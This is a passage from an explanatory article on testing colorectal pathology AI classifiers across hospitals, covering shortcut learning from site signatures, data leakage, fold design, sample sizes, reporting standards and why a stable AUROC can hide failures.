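The MSI folds were especially uneven. One organisation supplied most of the patients with a known MSI status, so a single fold contained over three quarters of them. A network tested on that fold had trained on less than a quarter of the patients, so the stable result is impressive in that respect, but it is weak evidence against a shortcut. A site signature can't help to rank two patients from the same organisation, and most patients came from one, so the network had less to gain from the signature even when the hospitals were mixed. Echle and colleagues' classifier kept a stable AUROC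 in Yorkshire, which is better evidence that MSI predictions can carry over to new hospitals.

### Why do some predictions survive?

The two conditions that matter most are how clearly the property shows in the tissue and how unevenly it is spread across the hospitals. Across the six cancers, Howard and colleagues found little or no loss for most properties that pathologists judge by eye, such as tumour grade and the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer. MSI also has well-known visible signs. Properties with clear visible signs have likelihood ratios far from 1 in the odds formula, so the hospital's share of positive cases changes few decisions.

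Patients' ancestry depends heavily on where a hospital is and whom it serves. In breast cancer, the AUROC for predicting ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507 when the training and test slides came from different hospitals. The colorectal figure of 0.795 is harder to explain. The networks may have detected a tissue feature associated with ancestry. Alternatively, hospitals with similar patients may also have similar slides, so a signature learned at one would still work at another.

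A newer study contradicts earlier evidence that RNF43 mutations have no visible effect in bowel tumours. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 731 patients from three cohorts to predict many genetic changes at once. It predicted RNF43 mutations with an AUROC of 0.86 on 645 patients from two other cohorts and 0.80 on the TCGA collection, where Howard and colleagues' networks had predicted them no better than chance.

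The tissue therefore does contain signs associated with RNF43 mutations. Howard and colleagues' networks failed to learn them when trained on some TCGA hospitals and tested on others, perhaps because few of the training tumours had the mutation. Howard and colleagues also warn that chance can shift the results for rare mutations. So when a network scores an AUROC near 0.5 on hospitals it wasn't trained on, the tissue may still contain signs that the network didn't learn.

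### A detectable signature may go unused

A network's features can contain information about the hospital that has no effect on its predictions. In *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues showed this with a network trained only on ordinary photographs. They ran it on TCGA slides of many cancers, then trained a small classifier on its features to identify which of 24 institutions had supplied each slide. The classifier was right 70% of the time. The photograph network was never trained on tissue labels, so it can't have learned to distinguish hospitals as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

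A network with the same architecture, trained to name cancer types on TCGA slides, produced features that identified the institution 86% of the time, a rise of 16 points. Recognising the institution would help with that task, because 57 of the 141 institutions in the full collection supplied only one type of cancer. Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that the network had used the institution's signature to classify cancers. The rise fits that explanation, but it could also be harmless, because training on stained tissue could make any network more sensitive to small differences in stain. When they repeated the comparison within single cancer types, they still found an average advantage of 14%. The network was therefore not identifying the institution only through the cancer type, but it may simply have become better at detecting differences in stain.

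The same distinction applies to pathology foundation models, whose features reveal both the hospital and the tumour. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) use mainly breast cancer data to argue that what matters is which of the two dominates.

Experiments on chest X-rays show that a classifier can encode information without relying heavily on it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs and varied how much their features revealed about the patient's age. In one training set, patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. In another, the ages were balanced. Brown and colleagues then compared classifiers from both sets whose features revealed age equally well, to within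 about nine years. Error rates differed by an average of 47% per decade of age for classifiers trained on the unbalanced set, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the balanced set.

This is hard to judge in practice. In *XDEEP-MSI*, Bustos, Payá and colleagues (2021) trained an MSI classifier on tissue microarrays, glass slides that each hold small cores of tumour from dozens of patients. Most patients came from EPICOLON, a Spanish project with 25 hospitals, where 7.4% of tumours had MSI. The others came from a single hospital in Alicante, where 34% did (the published counts after image processing give 27%).

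These conditions can produce a shortcut, and the network's features were more strongly associated with the project than with MSI. On a scale where 0 means complete independence, the association was 0.17 for the project and 0.08 for MSI. Bustos and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty for features that revealed the project, the patient or the glass slide. The association with the project fell to 0.02, but the AUROC for patches from all patients stayed at 0.87. If the original predictions had depended heavily on the project, removing most of that information should have lowered the AUROC.

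But the original network's AUROC was 0.97 for the Alicante patients and 0.82 for the EPICOLON patients. Many of the Alicante glass slides held only MSI tumours or only stable ones, so a network that recognised the slide could predict the label from it. Bustos and colleagues had split the data by patient, which allowed cores from one glass slide to appear in both the training and the validation data. Retraining couldn't remove this link between slide and label, and the AUROC for Alicante was still 0.96 afterwards. The network may therefore have continued to use the glass slide as a shortcut after it stopped using the project, which would also help to explain why the overall AUROC didn't fall.

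This limits what the within-hospital check in the first example can establish. An AUROC above 0.5 at a single hospital means the classifier recognises more than just the hospital, but the classifier could still be recognising batches of slides within that hospital.

### Biology can be a shortcut too

A shortcut can also come from the tumour itself. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* summarises a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* of more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. In its main example, a model may learn that BRAF mutations often occur with MSI and use signs of MSI to predict the mutations.

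BRAF mutation and MSI are closely linked in colorectal cancer. According to *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), about 8% to 12% of tumours have a BRAF mutation. Among MSI tumours, the mutation is strongly associated with non-inherited cases, in which a chemical change called methylation silences the repair gene MLH1. It is uncommon in patients with Lynch syndrome, the inherited form.

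A hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours shows how far the link can take a classifier:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| Stable | 40 | 810 |

Suppose a classifier recognises MSI perfectly and calls every MSI tumour BRAF-mutated and every stable tumour unmutated. If it correctly classifies 60% of the mutated tumours and 90% of the unmutated ones, its AUROC is 0.75. Within either the MSI tumours or the stable tumours alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

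The Warwick team found this kind of pattern in real models. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested models within subgroups, such as only MSI tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks, the models also added little to what pathologists already record. Their accuracy was just over 80%, while tumour grade alone gave around 75%.

Gustav and colleagues report colorectal results for the same kind of test. On the two cohorts held out from training, their network's AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among microsatellite-stable tumours, AUROCs for individual mutations were only about 0.60 to 0.70. These subgroup figures are imprecise because only 39 of the stable tumours had a BRAF mutation and 20 had an RNF43 mutation. Still, they suggest that the network also detected weak signs of the mutations themselves. The high AUROC for RNF43 is probably due largely to MSI as well.

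The network's errors followed the same pattern. It tended to give MSI tumours high BRAF scores even when they had no BRAF mutation, and stable tumours low scores even when they had one. The pattern was reversed for KRAS, which is mutated less often in MSI tumours.

Leaving MSI out of the training labels made little difference. The AUROC for BRAF fell from 0.83 to 0.82 in one cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. The network evidently learns the signs of MSI from the BRAF labels, because those signs help it predict BRAF.

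Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance of MSI tumours as a shared phenotype, produced by MSI and the mutations that accompany it, rather than a confounder. The Warwick team calls the use of such correlations a shortcut. Both descriptions fit the data, but the choice between them matters less than whether the link between BRAF and MSI is the same wherever someone uses the classifier.

Training and testing on different hospitals won't reveal this shortcut if the link between MSI and BRAF mutations is similar at all of them. BRAF prediction held up in Howard and colleagues' test, but their network could have relied on signs of MSI that look alike everywhere instead of recognising the mutation itself. The link can vary between hospitals, though. Suppose a clinic that specialises in inherited cancer also has 150 MSI tumours and 850 stable ones, but only 15 of the MSI tumours have a BRAF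 mutation instead of 60. The hypothetical classifier's AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.56, even if staining and scanning were identical and it still recognised MSI perfectly.

A classifier that relies on MSI to predict BRAF mutations also defeats one of the main purposes of BRAF testing. As Bustos and colleagues explain, laboratories test MSI tumours for BRAF mutations to help decide which patients need a genetic test for Lynch syndrome, because a mutation suggests that the tumour is not inherited. The classifier would label most of these tumours as mutated, so patients with Lynch syndrome could miss the genetic test.

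## How should a cross-site test be designed?

A test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the test images. If the shade of a hospital's eosin predicts MSI in the training data, it also predicts MSI for that hospital's other patients, so a classifier that relies on the shade will score well on them too. The main decision in designing a cross-site test is therefore what the training and test images may have in common. The table lists designs from weakest to strongest.

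| Design | Training and test data may share | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch split | slides, patients, hospitals | failure to learn the classes at all | memorised patients, site signatures |
| Patient split | hospitals | memorised patients | reliance on site signatures |
| Preserved-site cross-validation | the collection | reliance on the training hospitals | habits common to the whole collection |
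| Leave-one-site-out | the collection | a particular hospital where the classifier fails | habits common to the whole collection |
| One locked external cohort | nothing | a loss at one new hospital | differences between new hospitals |
| Several external cohorts | nothing | how much results vary between hospitals | problems that archived, selected slides don't show |
| Prospective use | nothing | failures on current, unselected cases; effects on decisions | later changes of stain, scanner or patients |

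This order assumes that the tests are similar in size. For example, holding out each of twenty hospitals from training in turn and testing on it can reveal more than testing on a single external cohort of thirty patients.

### Keeping patients apart

A random patch split puts patches from the same slide in both the training and the test data. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared this with a split by patient on breast, heart and other tissue, none of it colorectal. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients from cross-validation, where 0 is no better than guessing.

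| Task | Random patch split | Patient split |
|---|---|---|
| Naming 11 normal organs | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Detecting heart failure | 0.959 | 0.852 |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 0.989 | 0.695 |
| Eight types of breast tumour | 0.945 | 0.561 |

The organs probably look so different that recognising the patient doesn't help. The random split made the harder tasks look much easier than they were. A small gap on an easy task therefore doesn't show that a random split is safe for a hard one.

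MSI prediction is very vulnerable to this leak, because all patches from a tumour carry the same label and recognising the patient gives the answer. A result from cervical cell images suggests that tissue naming is no safer, even though a slide usually contains several tissue classes. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* describes a 2026 comparison on a dataset with about 29 cells of mixed classes per slide. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.4% when all cells from each slide were kept on the same side of the split. The gap was the same when the random split used an equally small training set, so the loss of training images wasn't the cause.

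Bussola and colleagues also describe a check for leakage. The researcher gives each patient a random label, applies it to all of that patient's patches, and trains as usual. The labels are tied only to patient identity, so the model should score about 0 on the test if the split is sound. A clearly higher score means that patient identity is leaking into the test.

A patient split can still leave every hospital on both sides. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, looked for shared patients and hospitals in the data behind models that answer written questions about slides. TCGA identifiers make this simple. In TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1, BH is the institution, A0BS the patient and DX1 the slide. The overlap is the share of test patients, or of test institutions, that also occur in training:

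overlap = |test ∩ training| / |test|

In one benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in the training set. In another, the two sets shared no patients, but every institution in the test set also appeared in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues then tested one published model on a benchmark that included both patients from the model's training data and new patients. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for the training patients in all four subsets they examined. Two of these subsets overlap, although the paper calls them independent. One contains uterine cancers, and the other contains the same uterine cancers plus colon cancers. Subtracting the first from the second gives an accuracy on colon cancer of about 64% for both training patients (roughly 86 of 135 answers) and new patients (14 of 22). There are too few new patients to confirm or rule out a gap of several points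 for colon cancer.

### Building folds from whole hospitals

Preserved-site cross-validation assigns whole hospitals to folds. Hospitals differ in size and in their share of positive cases, so a random assignment can produce very unequal folds. To avoid this, Howard and colleagues choose the assignment with a quadratic programme, which minimises a sum of squares under fixed constraints.

Let *k* be the number of folds, *n*_sf the number of patients with label *f* at hospital *s*, and *N*_f the total with that label. The variable *m*_sc is 1 if hospital *s* goes into fold *c* and 0 otherwise. The programme minimises

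Σ_c Σ_f (Σ_s *m*_sc *n*_sf − *N*_f/*k*)²

subject to Σ_c *m*_sc = 1 for every hospital *s*.

The inner sum counts the patients with label *f* in fold *c*, and *N*_f/*k* is the number that fold would have if those patients were split evenly. The constraint places each hospital in exactly one fold. Only the objective is convex, though Howard and colleagues describe the whole problem that way. The variables must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem hard to solve. If fractions were allowed, putting a third of every hospital in each of three folds would give an error of zero, but the hospitals would no longer be kept in separate folds.

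Take six hospitals with 210 slides, one per patient, of which 30 are positive:

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Positive | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

An even three-way split has 10 positive and 60 negative slides per fold.

| Fold | Slides | Positive | Negative | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+F | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
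| B+E | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| C+D | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **210** | **30** | **180** | **0** |
| A+C | 100 | 19 | 81 | 9² + 21² = 522 |
| B+F | 60 | 4 | 56 | 6² + 4² = 52 |
| D+E | 50 | 7 | 43 | 3² + 17² = 298 |
| **Total** | **210** | **30** | **180** | **872** |

Six hospitals can be divided into three non-empty folds in 90 ways, and only the division into A+F, B+E and C+D gives an error of zero. With these folds, each network trains on 140 slides, 20 of them positive. With the uneven folds, the network tested on A+C trains on 110 slides, 11 of them positive, while the one tested on B+F trains on 150, 26 of them positive. A difference between their scores could come from the amount of training data.

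Negative slides contribute 746 of the 872 error points because the programme counts patients and there are more negatives. If the positive class is rare, dividing each squared term by *N*_f² would give both classes equal weight.

Differences between hospitals can still affect the AUROC when the folds are balanced. Fold B+E has 10 positive and 60 negative slides, which form 600 positive-negative pairs, and 332 of these pair a slide from B with one from E. If the network scores all of E's slides higher because of their stain, the fold's AUROC rises, because 30% of E's slides are positive, compared with 8% of B's. Researchers should therefore also calculate the AUROC within each hospital that has enough positive cases.

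Howard and colleagues found perfectly balanced folds for 32 of their 58 prediction tasks, but balance was hard to achieve for colorectal cancer because few hospitals contributed cases to TCGA. No solver can balance the MSI folds, for example, without splitting the organisation that supplied most of the patients, so it may be better to use that organisation's patients as a separate test set.

The method can also be too strict. Howard and colleagues point out that it can remove a real link between tissue and label if the link occurs at only one hospital. For example, if one hospital supplied all the signet-ring cancers, the network tested there would not have been trained on any.

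### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Leave-one-site-out testing makes each hospital its own fold, so it shows at which hospitals a classifier fails. In the example, hospital A would give a usable result. Hospital F has no positive slides, so its AUROC can't be calculated. Hospital D has one positive slide, so its AUROC would be the share of its 29 negative slides that score lower than the positive one.

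This design also tends to slightly underestimate performance at a new source. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), a study of heart recordings, explains that ordinary cross-validation overestimates this performance because the test sources also appear in training. Leaving one source out has the opposite bias because each network trains on one source fewer than the final model will. This bias can't be reduced by adding folds, because each extra fold would require another source.

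Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal, internal-external and external validation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Leave-one-site-out testing is internal-external validation. Each network is tested on a hospital it was not trained on, but all the hospitals come from the dataset that the researchers used to develop the method, so they may share patient selection rules, a scanner model or an annotation team. Howard and colleagues still treat external validation as the gold standard because it also guards against signatures common to an entire dataset.

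### New hospitals and current patients

An external cohort is locked if the researchers fix the model weights, image processing, decision threshold, class matching and exclusion rules before they see its results. One locked cohort can reveal a drop in performance at one hospital, but researchers need several cohorts, with a separate result for each, to tell whether that hospital is typical.

Prospective use means running the classifier on new cases as they arrive, including the folded slides, failed scans and rare tumours that someone assembling an archive might leave out. The laboratory can first run the classifier without showing pathologists the output, to measure its accuracy on current cases. Testing whether the tool improves decisions takes a trial. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues wrote CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for such trials, in response to the view that AI needs prospective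 evaluation to show an effect on health. Howard and colleagues recommend prospective checks at individual hospitals if the outcome varies strongly between sites, even after a successful external test, because a classifier may keep biases it learned from the stains used at the training hospitals.

### Which data may each step see?

A locked cohort stops being independent as soon as someone uses it to make a choice.

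| Step | Data it may use |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a feature model | slides from hospitals other than the test hospitals |
| Training the classifier | images and labels from the training hospitals |
| Choosing the network, checkpoint and threshold | validation patients, preferably from a training hospital kept aside for this |
| Setting the stain reference and average colours | training slides |
| Matching classes and writing exclusion rules | written class definitions and training slides |
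| Adapting to a new hospital, if the method requires it | patients from that hospital who are not in the test |
| Final scoring | test images and labels, once |

The same rules apply inside cross-validation. A researcher could train on B+E, choose the checkpoint on C+D, and test on A+F. Choosing the checkpoint on A+F would use the test fold for tuning.

Choosing the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) that scores best on the test patients can overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 85% at the new hospital, and the test includes 100 patients. The standard error is 3.6 percentage points. If the checkpoints' random errors were independent, the best would score about 1.87 standard errors too high, or 91.7%. Their errors are correlated, because all of them classify the same patients. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess, but the best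 score would still be about 88.3%, roughly 3 points above the true accuracy.

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) is a colorectal study that documents its choices well. The researchers chose their prompt on 450 validation patches, 50 per class, and did not use CRC-VAL-HE-7K to select any model, prompt or setting. They also disclose that they used CRC-VAL-HE-7K more than once and that it doesn't separate two hospitals.

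**Normalising with test-set statistics.** Recolouring each slide to a fixed reference from the training data is harmless, because the result depends only on that slide. But subtracting the average colour of the whole test set makes each patient's prediction depend on the other patients in the test. Jahanifar and colleagues reserve the term "domain generalisation" for methods that use no data from the target site, and call methods that use some, with or without labels, "domain adaptation". Adaptation is legitimate if a hospital could do it in practice, but the researcher should estimate the average colour from target-site patients who aren't in the test set, and shouldn't compare the adapted classifier with an unadapted one as if both had the same information.

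**Merging labels after seeing the results.** Suppose a test has 100 patches in each of six classes, and the network labels 30 stroma patches as muscle and 25 muscle patches as stroma. Merging the two classes turns these 55 errors into correct answers and raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The merger may be reasonable, as when two datasets define the classes differently, but researchers should decide on it before running the network on the test images. If they notice the problem only later, the paper should report accuracy both with and without the merger.

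**The same rule for excluding poor slides should apply at every site.** If 20 of 200 external slides are blurred, and the classifier is right on 90% of the sharp slides and 50% of the blurred ones, its accuracy is 86%. Excluding the blurred slides raises it to 90%, which could hide the entire drop in accuracy from the home hospital if that hospital's blurred slides stayed in. In Saillard and colleagues' test of an MSI classifier, 64 of 600 slides failed the quality check on at least one of two scanners. The number of rejected slides should be reported with the results, because those patients get no prediction.

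**Pretraining on the test slides.** A feature model may have been pretrained on the test hospital's slides before anyone trained a classifier on its features. Pretraining doesn't use the labels, but it does expose the model to the hospital's stain and scanner. Grisi and colleagues looked for this effect in oesophageal cancer. They measured the distance from a patch's features to those of different tissue at the same hospital, and divided it by the distance to those of the same tissue at other hospitals. A higher ratio means that the features reflect tissue more and hospital less. For Midnight-12k, pretrained only on TCGA, the ratio was 2.5 times as high on TCGA patches as on patches from other sources. For Phikon, also pretrained only on TCGA, it was 1.35 times as high. That is less than the 1.45 times for Virchow, which they don't list among the models exposed to TCGA. TCGA patches therefore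 seem to be easier for other reasons too, and the size of a gain doesn't prove that pretraining caused it.

If a developer doesn't publish the pretraining data, using a test cohort that no developer could have downloaded is safer than checking the model's features for signs of contamination. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a check, which tests whether the patient or institution can be identified from the features and treats success as a sign of contamination. But Dehkharghanian and colleagues showed that the institution can often be identified even from the features of a network trained only on photographs, so the check would raise many false alarms.

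### How many patients?

The number of patients in the rarest class usually limits a test. At hospital E, with six positive slides, a classifier that finds five has a sensitivity of 83%. For a proportion *p* among *n* patients, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five out of six it runs from 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with a classifier that misses more than half of the positives and with one that finds nearly all. With 50 out of 60, the interval is 72% to 91%.

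Patches can make a small sample look large. Suppose the test has 300 debris patches from six patients and the classifier gets 90% right. Treating the patches as independent gives an interval of 86% to 93%. But if results for two patches from one patient have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size with *b* = 50 patches per patient is

300 / (1 + (*b* − 1)ρ) = 300 / 15.7 ≈ 19

and the interval widens to between 69% and 97%. In practice, the correlation is unknown, so researchers usually resample whole patients, recalculate the accuracy each time and report the range. Six patients are too few for that to work well.

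A common rule asks for at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept it as a starting point but prefer to calculate the number for the model and setting. For the AUROC, they recommend a standard error of at most 0.0255, which gives a 95% interval no wider than 0.10. If *C* is the expected AUROC, φ the share of positive patients and *N* the number of patients, the standard error is approximately the square root of

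*C*(1 − *C*)[1 + (*N*/2 − 1)((1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*))] / [*N*²φ(1 − φ)]

Solving for *N* gives these requirements:

| Expected AUROC | Share of positive patients | Patients needed | Positive patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12.9% | 350 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 825 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 12.9% | 808 | 104 |

The rule of 100 is about right for the weaker classifier and more than twice what is needed for the stronger one. These numbers are for measuring one AUROC, but measuring a loss requires subtracting one uncertain AUROC from another. If both have a standard error of 0.0255, the difference has an interval of about ±0.07, which is too wide to confirm a loss of 0.05.

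Assessing calibration often takes more patients. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0% to 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. The usual rule for a calibration curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

### How many hospitals?

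More patients at one hospital make the result for that hospital more precise, but say little about the next one. If accuracy varies between hospitals roughly according to a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*h*)

where *h* is the number of hospitals tested, *s* the standard deviation of their results, and *t* a value from Student's distribution with *h* − 1 degrees of freedom.

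Suppose three hospitals have accuracies of 92%, 88% and 84%. The mean is 88% and *s* is 4 points, but *t* is 4.30, so the interval is 88% ± 20 points. Accuracy at a fourth hospital could be anywhere from 68% to 100%. With ten hospitals and the same spread, *t* drops to 2.26 and the interval is about 79% to 97%. Testing at two or three external hospitals can therefore show that a classifier sometimes fails, but it can't usefully predict accuracy at the next hospital. The hospitals also need to differ in ways that could affect accuracy. Ten hospitals that send their slides to one laboratory for staining and scanning provide only one example of each.

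### What do colorectal studies do?

External tests are far from universal. Baumann, Carreño-Martinez and colleagues, in *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer*, reviewed 66 deep learning studies published between 2015 and September 2024. They included only studies with results per slide or per patient, which left out purely patch-based work. They give the share with external validation by task rather than for all 66 studies:

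| Task | Studies | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 16 | 43.8% |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 9 | about 30% |
| Tumour grade | 4 | one study |
| Depth of invasion | 1 | yes, 42 patients |

MSI was the most studied task, covered by 39 of the 66 papers. A third of the MSI papers used one patient cohort, 35% used two and 29% used more. Having two cohorts doesn't guarantee an external test, because researchers can pool them before splitting the data into training and test sets. Of the BRAF studies, 56.3% used more than one cohort but only 43.8% validated externally.

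Nearly half of the studies (31 of 66) used TCGA. Baumann and colleagues warn that TCGA's slides were not selected for diagnosis, so results on them may not carry over to routine cases. They also found that papers often don't list which TCGA slides they used for training and testing or explain why they excluded others. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a study split the slides by patient or used a preserved-site split. Only eight of the 66 studies released their model's weights, which another hospital would need to run its own external test.

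### What should a report of the test contain?

For a study of diagnostic accuracy, the current standard is STARD-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 STARD checklist after consulting more than 240 people. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* bear directly on cross-site tests:

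- the manufacturer and model of the devices that captured the data, and the image processing in enough detail to repeat it;
- which decision thresholds the researchers fixed in advance and which they explored afterwards;
- the intended sample size and how they arrived at it;
- a diagram of how many participants entered and left the study;
- how an external dataset differs from the training, validation and test sets.

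A checklist doesn't enforce good design. In one completed copy, for a study that analysed sound recordings, the entry for sample size is blank.

Colorectal studies need to report some details that a general checklist doesn't spell out. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcome varies between hospitals, so that readers can judge how much a site signature could help the classifier. Zhang and colleagues ask for a list of every dataset used in training, including pretraining, and any overlap in patients or institutions with the test data. They want separate results for cases with and without that overlap. A table with one row per hospital, listing the number of patients and positive cases, scanner, staining laboratory, exclusions and result, would cover most of this.

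Reviewers use separate tools to judge finished studies. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the assessment of quality, bias and applicability for prediction models. QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, is the newest tool for diagnostic accuracy. According to the University of Bristol, it has reviewers define the ideal trial for their question before they assess any study. It also helps researchers to do this before collecting slides, because they then have to name the hospitals, patients and decision the classifier is meant for.

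## What does a cross-site result show?

A classifier that is 92% accurate at its training hospital and 80% accurate at a new one has lost 12 percentage points. Differences in image appearance, class frequencies or labelling rules could each explain part of the loss, and so could chance.

### Splitting a fall into its parts

Suppose this hypothetical classifier labels image patches by tissue type. At its training hospital, stroma makes up 20% of the patches. The classifier correctly labels 80% of the stroma patches and 95% of all others, so its overall accuracy there is 92%.

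To check the labels, a pathologist from the home hospital relabels a random sample of the new hospital's patches by the home rules, without seeing the classifier's predictions. If accuracy against these labels is 85% instead of 80%, different labelling accounts for 5 of the 12 points. The sample has to include patches that the classifier got right, because rechecking only its errors can raise accuracy but never lower it. MSI labels can be checked by retesting a sample of tumours with the home hospital's laboratory method. In the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, sensitivity differed significantly between external datasets labelled only with a genetic test and the other external datasets.

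When labeled by the home hospital's rules, 40% of the new hospital's patches are stroma. We can reweight the home accuracies, 80% for stroma and 95% for other tissue, to that share, using the same method as for case mix. This gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 95% = 89%, so class frequencies explain 3 points of the drop in accuracy. They would not have changed balanced accuracy.

The remaining 4-point drop, from 89% to 85%, could come from changed appearance or from chance. Resampling whole patients at both hospitals gives a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. If accuracy varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points and each hospital has 100 patients, the interval is about 4 points either way, so the remaining loss could be from about 0 to 8 points. A conclusion about hospitals in general requires resampling hospitals first and then patients within them, which is impossible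 with one external hospital.

Reweighting can't work if the new hospital's images resemble none of the home images, because there is nothing to reweight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relation between input and label only on the kinds of input that both sites share. It separately counts the losses from moving between each site's own inputs and that shared set.

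When two causes interact, the answer depends on which one the researcher changes first. In an earlier example, a new stain alone cost 2 points, a new scanner alone cost 3, and both together cost 17. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over the possible orders. For two causes *A* and *B*, with *L* as the loss when only the causes in brackets change, the share of *A* is

½[*L*(*A*) + *L*(*A*,*B*) − *L*(*B*)]

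This attributes 8 points of the loss to the stain and 9 to the scanner. The shares add up to the full 17-point loss, but they can't be used to predict how much fixing one cause would recover. In this case, going back to the old scanner would recover 15 points rather than the 9 attributed to it.

No colorectal study seems to have split a loss this way. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, did so for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When they tested on a different annotator's outlines, annotation accounted for a 7.4% loss in overlap with the reference outline, and image acquisition for 1.6%. When they tested on a different centre, annotation accounted for 2.6% and acquisition for 6.5%.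 In both tests, the method attributed the larger loss to the factor they had changed, but the spread around each figure was larger than the figure itself.

A result that doesn't fall needs the same checks, because easier cases or cleaner labels can cancel a loss caused by the images.

### Why a stable AUROC can hide a failure

In *Area under the curve may hide poor generalisation to external datasets*, Kleppe (2022) counted 12 published studies that predicted MSI from colorectal slides, 11 of which reported the AUROC. A hospital's results depend on how common MSI is and on the decision threshold, neither of which affects the AUROC.

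For example, if a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, a positive MSI result would be right 24% of the time when 10% of tumours have MSI and 42% of the time when 20% do. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* reports an internal test in which an MSI classifier gave 236 correct and 639 wrong positive results, so 27% of its positive results were right.

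A shift in the scores does more damage. Suppose the scores of stable and MSI tumours both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67% then place the two means 2.08 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(2.08/√2), or 0.93. If a new scanner moves every score by δ standard deviations while the threshold stays where it was, the results become

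sensitivity = Φ(1.64 + δ), specificity = Φ(0.44 − δ)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, 100 of them with MSI.

| Shift of all scores (δ) | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | MSI tumours missed | Stable tumours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 74% | 93% | 26 | 67 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 87% | 83% | 13 | 156 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 95% | 67% | 5 | 297 |
| +0.5 | 0.93 | 98% | 48% | 2 | 472 |
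| +1 | 0.93 | nearly 100% | 29% | 0 | 641 |

With a downward shift of δ = −1, the classifier misses five times as many MSI tumours. The shift can still look like an improvement, because 52% of positive results are correct instead of 24%.

### One threshold for nine cohorts

In *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer*, Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) used surgical specimens from 8,343 patients in nine cohorts. Of these patients' tumours, 1,020 had microsatellite instability (MSI). They trained nine networks, each on eight cohorts, and tested each network on the remaining cohort. A patient's score is the share of image patches that the network classifies as MSI, so a threshold of 0.25 flags a tumour when about a quarter or more of its patches are classified that way. The score is meant to rule out MSI in patients with low scores,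 who would then not need a laboratory test.

They compared several ways of setting the threshold. A fixed threshold is the same everywhere. A learned threshold is the average of the best thresholds in the eight training cohorts. A local threshold is set to catch 95% of the MSI tumours in the test cohort itself. In the table, "ruled out" is the share of all patients whom the network correctly cleared. Most of the cohort figures are calculated from the published counts.

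| Cohort | AUROC | MSI found, fixed 0.25 | Ruled out, fixed 0.25 | MSI found, learned | Ruled out, learned | Ruled out, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 111 of 112 | 7% | 111 of 112 | 13% | 77% |
| QUASAR (UK) | 0.93 | 244 of 245 | 23% | 243 of 245 | 37% | 61% |
| NLCS (Netherlands) | 0.92 | 221 of 224 | 37% | 217 of 224 | 52% | 62% |
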